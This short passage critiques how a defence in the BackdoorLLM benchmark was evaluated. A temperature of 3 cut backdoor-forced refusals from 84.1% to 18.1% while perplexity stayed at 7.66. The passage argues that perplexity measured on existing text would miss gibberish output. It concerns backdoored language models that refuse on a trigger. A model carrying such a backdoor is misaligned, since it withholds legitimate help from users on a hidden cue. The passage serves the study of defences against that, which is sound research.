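Perplexity can miss problems too. One defence in *BackdoorLLM* changes the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. Setting it to 3 reduced forced refusals from 84.1% to 18.1% and left perplexity unchanged at 7.66. But a temperature that high usually makes a model write gibberish, and perplexity would not show this if the researchers measured it on existing text instead of the model's own answers.
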